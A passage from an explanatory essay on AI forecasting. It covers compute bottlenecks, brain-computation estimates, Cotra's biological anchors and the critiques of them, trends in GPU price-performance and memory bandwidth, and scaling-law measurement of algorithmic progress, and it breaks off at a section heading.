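People who think only the software is missing can accept much of this but reply that a discovery has to be paid for only once. Denain and Wu similarly suggest that competitors could learn what works from the leading developers and reproduce it for a fraction of the cost. MiniMax's larger share for final runs fits this idea but Z.ai's share doesn't, so Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive. Epoch AI expects the leading models' abilities to become widely available in less than a year, and points to open models that run on a personal computer.

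DeepSeek-V3 is a good test case because US export controls limited DeepSeek's access to advanced chips. Its final training run took 2.8 million GPU-hours, compared with 30.8 million on better chips for a version of Llama 3 that performed no better. Yet only 5 of the 17 innovations that Barnett catalogued for DeepSeek-V3 came from DeepSeek. Other organisations had done much of the search for these innovations on their own hardware. DeepSeek's chief executive also said that bans on advanced chips were the company's problem and that money never had been.

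GPT-5 is another case of progress without a larger final training run. OpenAI had increased training compute about a hundredfold with each numbered generation, and Epoch AI describes GPT-5 as an exception. But OpenAI's total computing capacity roughly quadrupled in 2025, so the company didn't make this progress on fixed hardware.

A more radical reply is that a new kind of AI might not need large amounts of computing power even the first time. The XLab study and Barnett's catalogue both concern the initial training of language models, and Byrnes expects a different kind of AI to reach human level. People learn with far less computation than the largest training runs use, so such a method may well exist, but researchers might still need large experiments to find it.

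A major advance that a team found and validated with little computing power would be strong evidence for the software side. The total would have to include failed attempts and the tests that showed the method still worked at scale, and the team couldn't have relied on lessons from other people's large experiments. The Transformer meets this standard only in part. Its first tests used little computing power, but researchers needed much larger runs to show what the design could do.

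Controlled trials could test the claim for current methods. In an article listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argue that the debate rests on unreliable data and that experiments are the best way to improve that data. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* includes a plan for randomised trials. One could give similar research teams different amounts of compute, then test their best ideas at a much larger scale. If teams with a tenth of the compute found improvements nearly as good as the other teams' improvements, the case for more hardware would be much weaker. If their choices regularly failed in large runs, the case would be stronger, at least for the kind of AI they were studying.

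## The case that comparisons with the brain settle little

People on both sides of the argument so far can accept Byrnes's estimate of the brain's computation. A third group doubts that any such estimate tells us much, because human-level AI might need a million times as much computation as the brain or a thousandth as much, depending on the algorithm. On this view, human-level AI need not arrive when computers pass the brain's figure, and if it doesn't appear soon afterwards, that doesn't show that it is far away.

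Yudkowsky (2021) argues in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that the arrival date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power it takes to build one at each level of knowledge. Available computing power rises steadily enough to extrapolate. Knowledge is much harder to graph, and we know almost nothing about how much computing power is needed at a given level of knowledge. He argues that ignorance of any one of these is enough to ruin a forecast.

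### Forecasts from the brain's speed

The roboticist Hans Moravec forecast in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that strong AI would arrive around 2010. As Yudkowsky retells it, Moravec estimated the brain's computation from the retina, the part neuroscientists understood best, and got 10¹³ operations per second. He then extended a graph of computer speeds to find when supercomputers would match it. In a 2005 postscript to *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom reports an IBM supercomputer that had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴, 26 times Moravec's figure, so supercomputers must have matched his estimate before 2008, the year Yudkowsky gives. Human-level AI did not arrive by 2010, even though the hardware reached Moravec's estimate ahead of his forecast.

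A bad estimate of the brain's computing power probably doesn't explain why Moravec's forecast was wrong. If computers double in speed every year, correcting an estimate that was a thousand times too low would have moved his date by only ten years, to 2020, which is why such forecasts looked robust. They also assume that AI arrives soon after the hardware does, and that premise is weaker.

Moravec had some evidence for that premise. In a 1997 paper that Bostrom quotes, he observed that AI researchers' machines had been stuck for decades at about a million instructions per second, which he compared to an insect's brain, because budgets shrank as fast as computers got cheaper. By 1997 personal computers did over 100 million, and machines were suddenly reading text and recognising speech. Bostrom concluded that AI had stagnated in the 1970s and 1980s for lack of hardware, and that this shortage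 would soon end. But progress after hardware improved doesn't show that hardware was the only obstacle.

Moravec's 1997 estimate for the brain was higher, at 10¹⁴ operations per second, and in 1998 he expected cheap machines to reach that speed in the 2020s. This forecast has held up better. An RTX 4090 does almost that many FLOP/s, and language models began to do a good deal of intellectual work in the same decade. But developers trained those models on thousands of chips, so the speed of cheap machines can't have made them possible.

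Bostrom took Moravec's 10¹⁴ as the lower end of a range. For the upper end he multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal, which gave about 10¹⁷ operations per second. His firing rate is at least a hundred times the one Carlsmith thinks most plausible. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. If speeds doubled every 12 to 18 months, supercomputers would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024. He allowed up to ten more years for AI researchers to get such machines. His "wild guess" about software was that by about 2012 neuroscientists would understand the brain's basic principles well enough to copy them.

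Supercomputers had passed the lower figure by 2005, but Bostrom wrote in a postscript that year that there had been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. In 2008 he still saw none, and he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 below 50%. The ten-year allowance makes his record look better, since it puts capable hardware in AI labs around 2014 to 2018, when neural networks were improving quickly. His account of the software has held up less well, since today's networks learn by backpropagation, which he described as biologically unrealistic and poor at scaling.

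Yudkowsky reports that in 2001 Ray Kurzweil put the brain at 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second and predicted that a $1,000 computer would match it in 2023. An RTX 4090 performs less than half a percent as many operations per second at 32-bit precision. Kurzweil also expected a $1,000 computer in 2049 to have ten billion times the brain's computing power. At a talk around 2004, Yudkowsky asked him why the trend would keep its pace once AIs that thought thousands of times faster than people were designing the chips. Kurzweil replied that their faster research was exactly what would keep it on track. His reply doesn't explain why much faster research would produce the same rate of progress.

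In *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, Grace (2015) of AI Impacts estimated when hardware that matches the brain would cost as much as hiring a person. She compared communication instead of arithmetic, because moving data often slows large computers down. Her unit was traversed edges per second, the number of connections in a network that a machine can follow each second. Counting each spike that crosses a synapse as one traversed edge, she estimated 1.8 × 10¹³ to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ for the brain, against 2.3 × 10¹³ for the best supercomputer. She expected hardware equal to the brain to cost $100 an hour between 2022 and 2029. By Moravec's estimate of the brain, hardware had already reached that price in 2015, and by Kurzweil's it was about four years away.

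AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) estimated a 30% chance that hardware already matched the brain at human cost, a 45% chance that it would by 2040, and a 25% chance that it would take longer. It set human cost at $100 an hour, or $2.6 million over three years, and put the brain's computation at 10¹⁶ to 3.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. To match the brain at that cost, hardware would have to provide 4 × 10⁹ to 1.3 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s per dollar. Cheap hardware in 2017 provided 3 × 10⁸ to 3 × 10¹⁰, and because the two ranges overlap, it might already have been sufficient. The estimates for later years assumed that price-performance would grow by somewhere between 16% and 78% a year.

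Software worse than the brain's would need better hardware to make up for it, so AI Impacts did not conclude that human-level AI was 30% likely to be ready. They also argued that if hardware mattered much more than software, human-level AI should arrive at about the same time as human-level hardware, and so might well have arrived already. They took its absence as some evidence that hardware doesn't matter that much, which is a modest inference but a more reliable one than any of the dates.

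### Cotra's biological anchors

All these forecasts leave out the cost of training. Ajeya Cotra included it in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI with the methods of 2020, and then when somebody could afford that much. "Transformative" here means, roughly, able to raise the world's economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. Epoch AI explains that her framework treats compute as a key bottleneck, so forecasters can use it as a measurable proxy for progress towards such a system.

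Cotra starts with the size of the finished system. Her central estimate for the brain is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. She expects engineers' designs to be somewhat less efficient than the brain, so she gives the AI ten times as much, or 10¹⁶ FLOP for each second of thought at human speed. For a neural network, she then calculates:

training FLOP = FLOP per second of thought × seconds per learning example × number of examples

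The number of examples rises slightly less than proportionally with the number of parameters. Existing networks have a fairly stable ratio of computation to parameters, which suggests the AI would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. The length of an example, which Cotra calls the effective horizon length, is how much experience the model needs before one can tell whether it is doing better or worse. It could be under a second for predicting the next word and months or years for learning a difficult new skill. She calls this length her biggest source of uncertainty and divides it into three cases.

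Cotra also uses three other kinds of anchor. The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a brain does by about age 32, which is 10²⁴ FLOP (10⁹ seconds at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s). She multiplies this by a thousand, partly because existing models need far more data than people do. The genome anchor is based on a neural network with about 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters, one for each byte in the human genome. The evolution anchor adds up the computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons. She assumes that about 10²¹ creatures were alive at any time, each with the computing power of a tiny worm, 10⁴ FLOP/s. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, that comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

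| Anchor | Median training FLOP | Probability Cotra gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, examples of about half a minute | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, examples of about nine hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, examples of about a year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any anchor predicts | no estimate | 10% |

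The lifetime figure in the table is ten times what the calculation gives, because Cotra discounts amounts of computation that companies could already afford. She argues that if a run that cheap could produce transformative AI, somebody would probably have done it already. She rules out anything below 10²³ FLOP, the size of the largest run of 2019, and partly discounts everything up to 10²⁷. Her argument is reasonable for methods that researchers had in 2020 or could have developed within a few years, but it is weak against Byrnes's view that nobody has found the right algorithm yet.

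To get a date, Cotra estimates how large a training run somebody could afford in each year, and how likely a run of that size is to be enough for transformative AI. In her best guess, the price of computation halves every two and a half years, and better algorithms halve the amount needed every two to three years. She expects spending on the largest training run to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, until it hits a limit of 1% of GDP. If even the evolution anchor is too low, she assumes that transformative AI won't arrive this century.

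Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) reports her results as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. These results depend heavily on the inputs. According to *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, her estimate for 2036 is 18% on her best guess, 2% on conservative assumptions and 45% on aggressive ones.

### Why the date moved

By 2022 Cotra had moved her own median to 2040. Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) describes the later revisions. In 2023 Tom Davidson added the possibility that AI speeds up AI research, which moved the model's median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox compared the assumptions with Epoch AI's measurements. When he ran Davidson's model with the measured values, it gave 2030.

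Most of the difference came from algorithms. Cotra had expected them to improve by about 30% a year, while Crox's figure was 200%, a tripling. Cotra relied mainly on one study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress than that because a transformative task might be harder to optimise than a simple test. She acknowledged that she had spent less time on this than on any other part of the model. By Alexander's count, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold.

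If the target is 10¹² times the starting level of effective compute, growth of 3.6-fold a year reaches it in about 22 years, and growth of 10.7-fold a year in less than 12. An anchor that is wrong by a factor of a thousand moves the date by only about five years at the slower rate and three at the faster one. The date from Cotra's biological anchors method therefore depends less on the brain than on the growth rates.

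Alexander goes further and thinks the choice between horizon lengths hardly matters. But the shortest and longest neural-network cases differ by a factor of 10⁷, a gap that takes almost seven years to close even at the faster rate. He also considers the shortest case refuted, because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds. Here he confuses the length of a task with the length of a training example. Language models learn largely by predicting the next word, yet Alexander notes that they now manage some tasks that take people hours.

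He does think Cotra was right about the bigger question, because progress since 2020 has come mostly from compute and has been smooth enough to measure. That supports her use of effective compute but gives much weaker support to the anchors, because Crox's calculation changed the growth rates after the fact and kept the biological estimates. If transformative AI arrives around 2030, several combinations of anchor and growth rate would fit that date.

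### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky thinks that correcting the inputs can't make the method work. He points out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, and nobody would forecast human-level AI for the year when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. That comparison looks silly because we know that chips and neurons use energy in completely different ways. He argues that they use computation just as differently, and that counting operations seems more sensible only because we know less about how the brain uses them or how a future AI would.

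The analogy between energy and computation shows that matching the brain on one resource proves nothing by itself, but it is a less convincing reason to treat the two resources alike. Computation is at least closely related to what a mind does, whereas a computer can waste almost any amount of energy on the same calculation. An estimate like Carlsmith's is therefore evidence of how much computation would be enough, but the brain's 20 watts is not similar evidence about energy. Forecasters also need to know how hard it is to find the right program.

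One could test the correspondence on simpler animals. Bostrom wrote that the computers of the 1970s had about as much computing power as insects and achieved roughly insect-level intelligence. Cotra's framework implies that the models of 2020 should have been somewhat more capable than bees and much less capable than mice, which she thought was not obviously wrong. Yudkowsky objects that if computing power were a good guide, supercomputers should do better at matching the agility and vision of spiders. There is also no obvious scale for comparing a 2020 language model that could write an essay with a bee that can find its way home. The test is therefore too vague to confirm the correspondence, which is a problem for anyone who wants to extend it to people.

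Yudkowsky also objects to how Cotra models algorithmic progress. If better algorithms only halve the compute needed for a fixed task every two to three years, researchers should have been able to match GPT-2 with pre-Transformer methods and about twice the compute, and to play professional-level Go with 2006 methods and 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's compute. He finds both implausible. The faster rate that Crox used weakens the first example, but it remains true that no single multiplier can describe an improvement whose size depends on scale, and that some old methods might never reach a modern result however long they ran.

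He expects researchers to look for methods that need less computing, so any estimate based on the methods of the day is likely to be too high. His example was mixture of experts, though he said he didn't really expect it to succeed. It has since turned out to be one of the larger gains in the XLab study. He was right that methods would change, but the example also supports Cotra's approach, because the benefit of mixture of experts can be measured reasonably well as effective compute. As Alexander observes, no new approach has yet made that measure useless.

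Yudkowsky also complains that forecasters always seem to put strong AI about thirty years away, an observation he credits to Charles Platt, and that Cotra's median of about 2050 fits this pattern. This is a reason for suspicion, but it can't show what is wrong with her calculation. Her revised date of 2040 doesn't fit the pattern, since it was only eighteen years away when she gave it.

### What a wide range can rule out

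Holden Karnofsky agrees with critics about most of the weaknesses in Cotra's method but still thinks it useful. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he argues that the anchors can be informative about dates without identifying the right algorithm. Cotra gives a 90% probability that the amount of computation in the evolution anchor, or less, would be enough for transformative AI, even with the methods of 2020. Anyone who agrees, and who expects computation to keep getting cheaper, should doubt that transformative AI is centuries away.

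An estimate of how much computation is enough for human-level AI can give a latest plausible date but not an earliest one, because a better algorithm might need far less computation than any of the anchors. Cotra tried to set a lower limit with her discount for affordable runs, but she based it on the behaviour of companies, not biology. Her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the ones Alexander now considers typical.

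The late limit also has weaknesses. Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger, objects that Cotra's model mostly restates the assumption that chips will keep getting cheaper, since enough years of falling prices would make almost any amount of computation affordable. Alexander answers that every forecast has background assumptions and that this assumption still lets Cotra calculate a date. He is right, but the date is only as reliable as the price trend. The limit also depends on the training methods working at sizes nobody has tried.

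Yudkowsky can accept the limit, because he expects AI sooner. Alexander mentions in his 2022 review that Yudkowsky gave even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky says that people can't time the arrival of strong AI until it is very close. But he does accept from the comparison with biology that the problem must be solvable in principle, since human brains already solve it, and so he is confident that strong AI will come eventually.

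## How fast chips improve in density, speed and price

Forecasts like Cotra's depend on how fast computation gets cheaper, which many people estimate using Moore's law, but the name refers to more than one claim. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he predicted a doubling every two years. Epoch AI describes the law as a doubling of transistor density, and Bengio and colleagues as a doubling of computing power.

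For about thirty years, density, clock speed and performance per dollar all rose together, so the difference between them hardly mattered. Then clock speeds almost stopped rising in the mid-2000s. Density now grows more slowly than Moore predicted, but performance per dollar still doubles roughly every two years.

### Transistor density

Between Intel's 4004 in 1971 and Nvidia's Rubin in 2026, the number of transistors per square millimetre grew about a millionfold, doubling every two and three-quarter years. The number of transistors per chip grew faster, doubling every two years on average, as Moore predicted, because chips also got larger. The 4004 measured about 12 square millimetres, while Rubin has two main dies (pieces of silicon), each close to the largest size that chip-making equipment can print, about 860 square millimetres.

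Nvidia's specifications suggest that density has grown more slowly in recent years. The P100 of 2016 has 15.3 billion transistors on 610 square millimetres and the H100 of 2022 has 80 billion on 814, so density doubled about every three years. Rubin has 4.2 times as many transistors as the H100, but it has two dies, so density has only about doubled in four years. These comparisons are rough because a chip's density depends on its mix of circuits as well as its manufacturing process.

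Nvidia adopted multiple dies for its Blackwell chips in 2024 because single dies were approaching the size limit, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026). A second die adds computing power, but the buyer also has to pay for more silicon, whereas higher density provides more transistors in the same area.

### Clock speed

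Smaller transistors also used to be faster. In 1974, Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out how to shrink transistors without making chips hotter, a method now called Dennard scaling. If engineers reduce a transistor's dimensions and voltage by 30%, it takes up half the area and can switch about 1.4 times as often. The energy per switch depends on the transistor's capacitance, which falls by 30%, and on the square of the voltage, which falls by half. Each switch therefore uses about a third of the energy, so the transistor uses half the power even at the higher clock speed. Because it also takes up half the area, the chip produces the same heat per square millimetre.

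Each generation of chips could therefore have twice as many transistors, running 40% faster, for the same power. The fastest Pentium 4 of 2004 ran at 3.8 gigahertz, about 5,000 times faster than the 4004, which ran at 740 kilohertz.

Dennard scaling ended because engineers couldn't keep lowering the voltage. A transistor conducts when the voltage at its gate passes a threshold. To keep a transistor fast at a lower voltage, engineers have to lower the threshold too, which exponentially increases the current that leaks through the transistor when it is off. By the mid-2000s leakage was wasting a large share of a chip's power. If the dimensions shrink by 30% but the voltage stays the same, a transistor running 1.4 times as fast uses as much power as before on half the area, so the heat per square millimetre doubles. Chip makers held clock speeds down to limit the heat. The fastest desktop processors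 now reach about 6 gigahertz in short bursts, only 1.6 times the 2004 figure.

Engineers could still fit more transistors on a chip, and they used the extra transistors to do more work per tick. An H100 has up to 16,896 cores for 32-bit arithmetic, each of which can do a multiplication and an addition on every tick. Extra cores let a chip do more calculations at once, but they don't speed up calculations that must be done one after another. This suits neural networks because most of their work is multiplying large tables of numbers, which can be split among many cores.

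Nvidia also built circuits for this kind of work, called tensor cores, which it introduced in 2017. Each one multiplied two four-by-four tables and added a third, doing 64 multiplications and 64 additions per clock tick. In 2016, Nvidia had added hardware for 16-bit numbers, which take half the memory of 32-bit ones and need smaller circuits. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the two changes together raised 16-bit performance roughly tenfold.

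Nvidia could make such changes only once, which is easy to forget when extrapolating from trends like "Huang's law", named after its chief executive Jensen Huang. In the version Nvidia presented in 2024, AI performance grew a thousandfold in eight years, or 138% a year. But this compares the P100, which does 19 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, to the B200, a Blackwell chip that does 20,000 trillion operations per second with 4-bit numbers. The B200's figure also assumes that half the numbers are zeros the chip can skip. With 16-bit numbers and no skipping, the B200 does 2,250 trillion FLOP/s, about 120 times the P100's speed, and part of that increase comes from tensor cores and the second die.

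Number formats can't get much narrower. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that common formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that GPUs can keep improving at their past pace, because so much of that improvement came from short-term measures such as lower precision and multiple dies.

The best GPUs have improved almost as quickly as Intel's desktop processors did in the late 1990s, but they have also become more expensive and use more power. Between 2007 and 2025, the 16-bit performance of Nvidia's top GPU rose 69% a year, its launch price rose 23% a year, and its power consumption went from 171 watts to 1,100.

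### What a dollar buys

In an older study of price-performance, Epoch AI combined two datasets to get 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. It divided each GPU's peak 32-bit FLOP/s by its price and fitted an exponential trend. Price-performance doubled every 2.46 years (95% interval: 2.24 to 2.72), close to the two and a half years Cotra assumed. It grew faster for 26 GPUs that researchers had used in machine learning, but Epoch AI suspects this partly reflects laboratories choosing better GPUs over time.

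Del Sozzo and colleagues studied only Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, covering 102 models from 2007 to 2025, and couldn't find prices for about a third of them. The 16-bit speed of these GPUs doubled every 1.43 years, but launch prices also rose about 15% a year, so 16-bit performance per dollar took two years to double. They didn't adjust prices for inflation, which makes the growth in performance per dollar look slightly slower than it was.

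*To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026), a study of the cost of storing AI-generated content, fits a trend to Epoch AI's data on data-centre GPUs. The price of 16-bit performance falls 30% a year, or about 41% if the calculation counts the narrower number formats that newer chips support. After a 30% fall, a dollar buys 1/0.7, or 1.43, times as much performance, so price-performance grows 43% a year in the first case and 69% in the second.

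For its newer estimate, Epoch AI added up the performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025, across 24 types, and divided it by what buyers spent in inflation-adjusted dollars. Performance per dollar grew by an estimated 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%.

| Study | Chips and measure | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2006–2021 | 470 GPUs, 32-bit | 33% | 2.46 years |
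| Epoch AI, 2006–2021 | 26 GPUs used in machine learning, 32-bit | 40% | 2.07 years |
| Epoch AI, 2006–2021 | 57 GPUs with the best price-performance in their month, 32-bit | 26% | 2.95 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2007–2025 | Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 32-bit | 31% | 2.5 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2007–2025 | Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 16-bit | 41% | 2.0 years |
| *To Store or To Regenerate?* | Data-centre GPUs, 16-bit | 43% | 1.9 years |
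| *To Store or To Regenerate?* | Data-centre GPUs, with narrower formats | 69% | 1.3 years |
| Epoch AI, 2023–2025 | Average purchase, all formats | 49% | 1.7 years |

Much of the disagreement comes from number formats. With 32-bit numbers, the two long studies nearly agree. Del Sozzo and colleagues' 16-bit figure is higher than their 32-bit one partly because they use 32-bit speeds for GPUs from before 2016, which had no 16-bit hardware. Their trend therefore spreads the one-time gain from the new format over the whole period. Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, found that 16-bit speed grew only 36% a year, compared with Del Sozzo and colleagues' 62%. Del Sozzo and colleagues explain that Epoch AI's analyses treat tensor cores separately and include many less common chips. The 62% figure better describes what buyers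 of Nvidia GPUs got, but it is riskier to extrapolate.

Epoch AI's newer estimate tries to avoid the problem by multiplying a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so a chip gets no extra credit for doing twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones. This doesn't work perfectly for the GB300, the Blackwell chip on which buyers spent most in late 2025. Epoch AI credits it with roughly 200 times the P100's performance, or about 60,000 trillion bit-operations per second. Del Sozzo and colleagues' figures for the B300, the same generation of GPU, come close to this only with 4-bit numbers, at 56,000 trillion, compared with 36,000 trillion for 8-bit numbers. By a rough calculation from Epoch AI's spending figures, counting the GB300 at its 8-bit rate would reduce the growth in average price-performance over the whole period from about 2.5 times to about 2 times.

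The period is also short enough for a single generation of chips to dominate it. Price-performance grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, while buyers mostly chose H100s, which in 2023 gave about a quarter more performance per dollar than the older A100. Buyers then switched to Blackwell chips, which gave nearly twice the H100's performance per dollar, or more, and average price-performance roughly doubled each year. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives growth of about 40% a year. The 49% figure is therefore weak evidence that the long-run trend has become faster, and Epoch AI's own overview of AI chips treats Blackwell as continuing a trend of doubling every two and a half years.

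The performance per dollar of the average purchase can also improve at a different rate from that of the best chip on sale. In Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e gives about two and a half times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, but most of the money went to Nvidia. The Nvidia H20, designed to comply with US export controls, gave only about a third as much performance per dollar as the H100, but buyers still spent over $4 billion on it in one quarter.

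The TPU's advantage comes partly from how Epoch AI measures prices. For Nvidia's chips it counts what customers pay, including Nvidia's profit, but for Google's it counts what Google pays its suppliers. The difference could be large. Buyers spent about $196 billion in 2025 on the chips in Epoch AI's data, while Epoch AI estimates that four chip designers' components cost roughly $53 billion. The two figures don't cover exactly the same companies, and designers also have to pay for research. Even so, competition could make AI chips much cheaper without any improvement in the technology, and a shortage could raise prices even as the technology improved.

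All these studies use the price of the chip, so they leave out most of the cost of a working data centre. Our World in Data notes that its price-performance figures omit electricity, cooling and infrastructure, and Epoch AI excludes servers and buildings. If those costs fall more slowly than the price of a FLOP, the total cost of using the chips will also fall more slowly. The studies also use peak performance from the manufacturers' specifications. Nvidia bases its figures on a clock speed that its GPUs can sustain only briefly before they overheat.

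### Memory

A chip's memory bandwidth is the amount of data it can move to or from its main memory each second. In Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, bandwidth has grown about 23% a year, far more slowly than arithmetic speed. At the rates Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, 16-bit performance per dollar would grow about 31-fold in ten years, while bandwidth per dollar would only double.

How much this matters depends on how many calculations a program does with each number it reads. An RTX 4090 can do about 83 FLOP in the time it takes to read one byte. When a simple language model writes for one user, it produces one token at a time. For each token, the chip reads every parameter and uses it in one multiplication and one addition. With 16-bit parameters, which take two bytes each, that is one FLOP per byte, so the arithmetic units would be idle about 99% of the time.

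Companies avoid most of this waste by handling many users' requests together, so the chip reads each parameter once and uses it for all of them. Training also processes many tokens at once. Slow memory is therefore a bigger obstacle to running one copy of a system quickly than to running many copies or training a new one. The price of a single human-level system for home use may fall much more slowly than one would expect from the FLOP/s figures.

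Nvidia reduced the problem in 2016 by adopting high-bandwidth memory, which more than doubled the bandwidth of its best data-centre GPU. Narrower number formats also help, because a chip can read four 4-bit parameters in the time it takes to read one 16-bit parameter. Bandwidth has therefore grown faster in parameters per second than in bytes per second, but this gain is running out because few narrower formats remain.

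FLOP/s can also understate progress when memory and the links between chips improve. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports a 2026 finding, based on an index that accounts for both, that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Both figures include the effect of buying more chips, so they don't measure the change in bandwidth per dollar. But they show that slow memory hasn't recently stopped the capacity to run AI from growing faster than arithmetic capacity.

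Memory also affects what AI chips cost, because high-bandwidth memory is their most expensive component. Epoch AI thinks it was perhaps the tightest constraint on chip production in late 2025, by which time demand for AI chips had already raised memory prices for makers of phones, cars and games consoles. Del Sozzo and colleagues expect the memory shortage to widen the gap between arithmetic and memory. Epoch AI's price-performance estimates stop at the end of 2025 and keep the price of most chips fixed over time, so they can't show how a memory shortage affects chip prices in 2026.

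### Cheaper chips and larger budgets

Training compute has grown much faster than price-performance. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train leading language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, while chip performance per dollar has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. The remaining factor of about 3.4 a year (5 divided by 1.49) comes from larger budgets, longer training runs and better use of the chips. On a logarithmic scale, cheaper computation accounts for about a quarter of the growth.

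Epoch AI also estimates that the cost of training grows 3.5-fold a year, so larger budgets could account for almost all the rest. Longer training runs are usually part of those larger budgets, because they use more hours of chip time. They are a separate source of growth only if cost is measured by the purchase price of the chips, since a developer can get more computation from the same chips by running them for longer.

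Another analysis by Epoch AI breaks the growth in training compute into factors. In leading training runs since 2018, the speed of each chip grew by a factor of 1.41 a year, the number of chips by 1.69 and the length of the run by 1.53. Utilisation, or how fully developers used their chips, improved by a factor of about 1.1 a year in the few models with data on it. The first factor measures chip speed, not cost, so it isn't another estimate of price-performance.

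Training runs can't keep getting longer at this rate. Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, partly because developers would do better to wait for improved methods and chips. It expects leading developers to reach that limit around 2027. They would then have to add chips even faster to keep training compute growing at the same rate.

Budgets have a limit too. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the largest training runs cost about $500 million. If that cost grew 3.5 times a year, it would reach about $260 billion in five years. A developer whose budget stopped growing would have to rely on cheaper chips for more compute. With compute per dollar growing 1.49 times a year, it would take four years to get the fivefold increase in training compute that leading developers have been getting every year. Bengio and colleagues expect that progress would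 then depend more on better algorithms.

A buyer who only wants to run a finished system depends much less on growing budgets. At the V100's price in 2020, chips that could do 10¹⁵ FLOP/s cost about $100,000. *To Store or To Regenerate?* prices a B200 at $40,000 in 2025, so the same 16-bit performance costs about $18,000. A collapse in AI spending might temporarily lower the price further by forcing Nvidia to accept smaller profits, but chip designers would then have less money to develop the next generation.

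## How fast training algorithms improve

A fixed budget trains better models every year, partly because chips get cheaper and partly because training methods improve. Chip makers publish speeds and prices, but researchers have to infer the efficiency of algorithms from how well models perform and how much computation went into training them. By most estimates, the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance falls by a factor of roughly three or more each year. The highest estimate is a factor of sixty.

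### Two ways of measuring

The more direct way to measure algorithmic progress is to track the least training compute that any model has needed to reach a chosen level of performance. This needs few assumptions, but only a handful of models set efficiency records at each level, so one unusual model can change the result. It also works only for levels that older methods reached, and nobody has tested what the methods of 2012 could achieve with the compute available in 2023.

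Researchers can instead fit an equation relating performance to compute, data and release date, using all the models with usable data. They then attribute to algorithms whatever improvement compute and data don't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* compares this to how economists estimate productivity as the growth left over after accounting for labour and capital. This method uses far more models, but the unexplained improvement also includes gains from better training text and the effects of any mistakes in the equation.

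### Reading a doubling time from a scaling law

The best-known statistical estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They start from a scaling law, an equation for how a model's errors shrink as developers make it larger or train it on more text:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, since nobody can predict text perfectly. A and B set the size of the errors that come from a limited model and limited text, and the exponents α and β set how quickly those errors shrink as N and D grow.

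Ho and colleagues then add the date:

L = E + (A/N^α) × e^(−pt) + (B/D^β) × e^(−qt)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and p and q are the yearly rates at which newer methods shrink the two errors. Over t years, newer methods multiply the error from limited text by e^(−qt), while doubling the text multiplies it by 2^(−β). These effects are equal when qt = β ln 2, so newer methods double the value of a given amount of text every (β/q) ln 2 years. Similarly, they double the value of a given number of parameters every (α/p) ln 2 years.

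Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so savings in parameters and in text multiply. If T_N and T_D are the two doubling times, the doubling time T_C for effective compute follows from

1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D

For example, if better methods doubled the value of parameters every 24 months and the value of text every 12, the compute needed to reach a given loss would halve every 8 months.

The equation wrongly assumes that every developer has equally good algorithms on a given date and that a new method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs.

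### Results up to 2023

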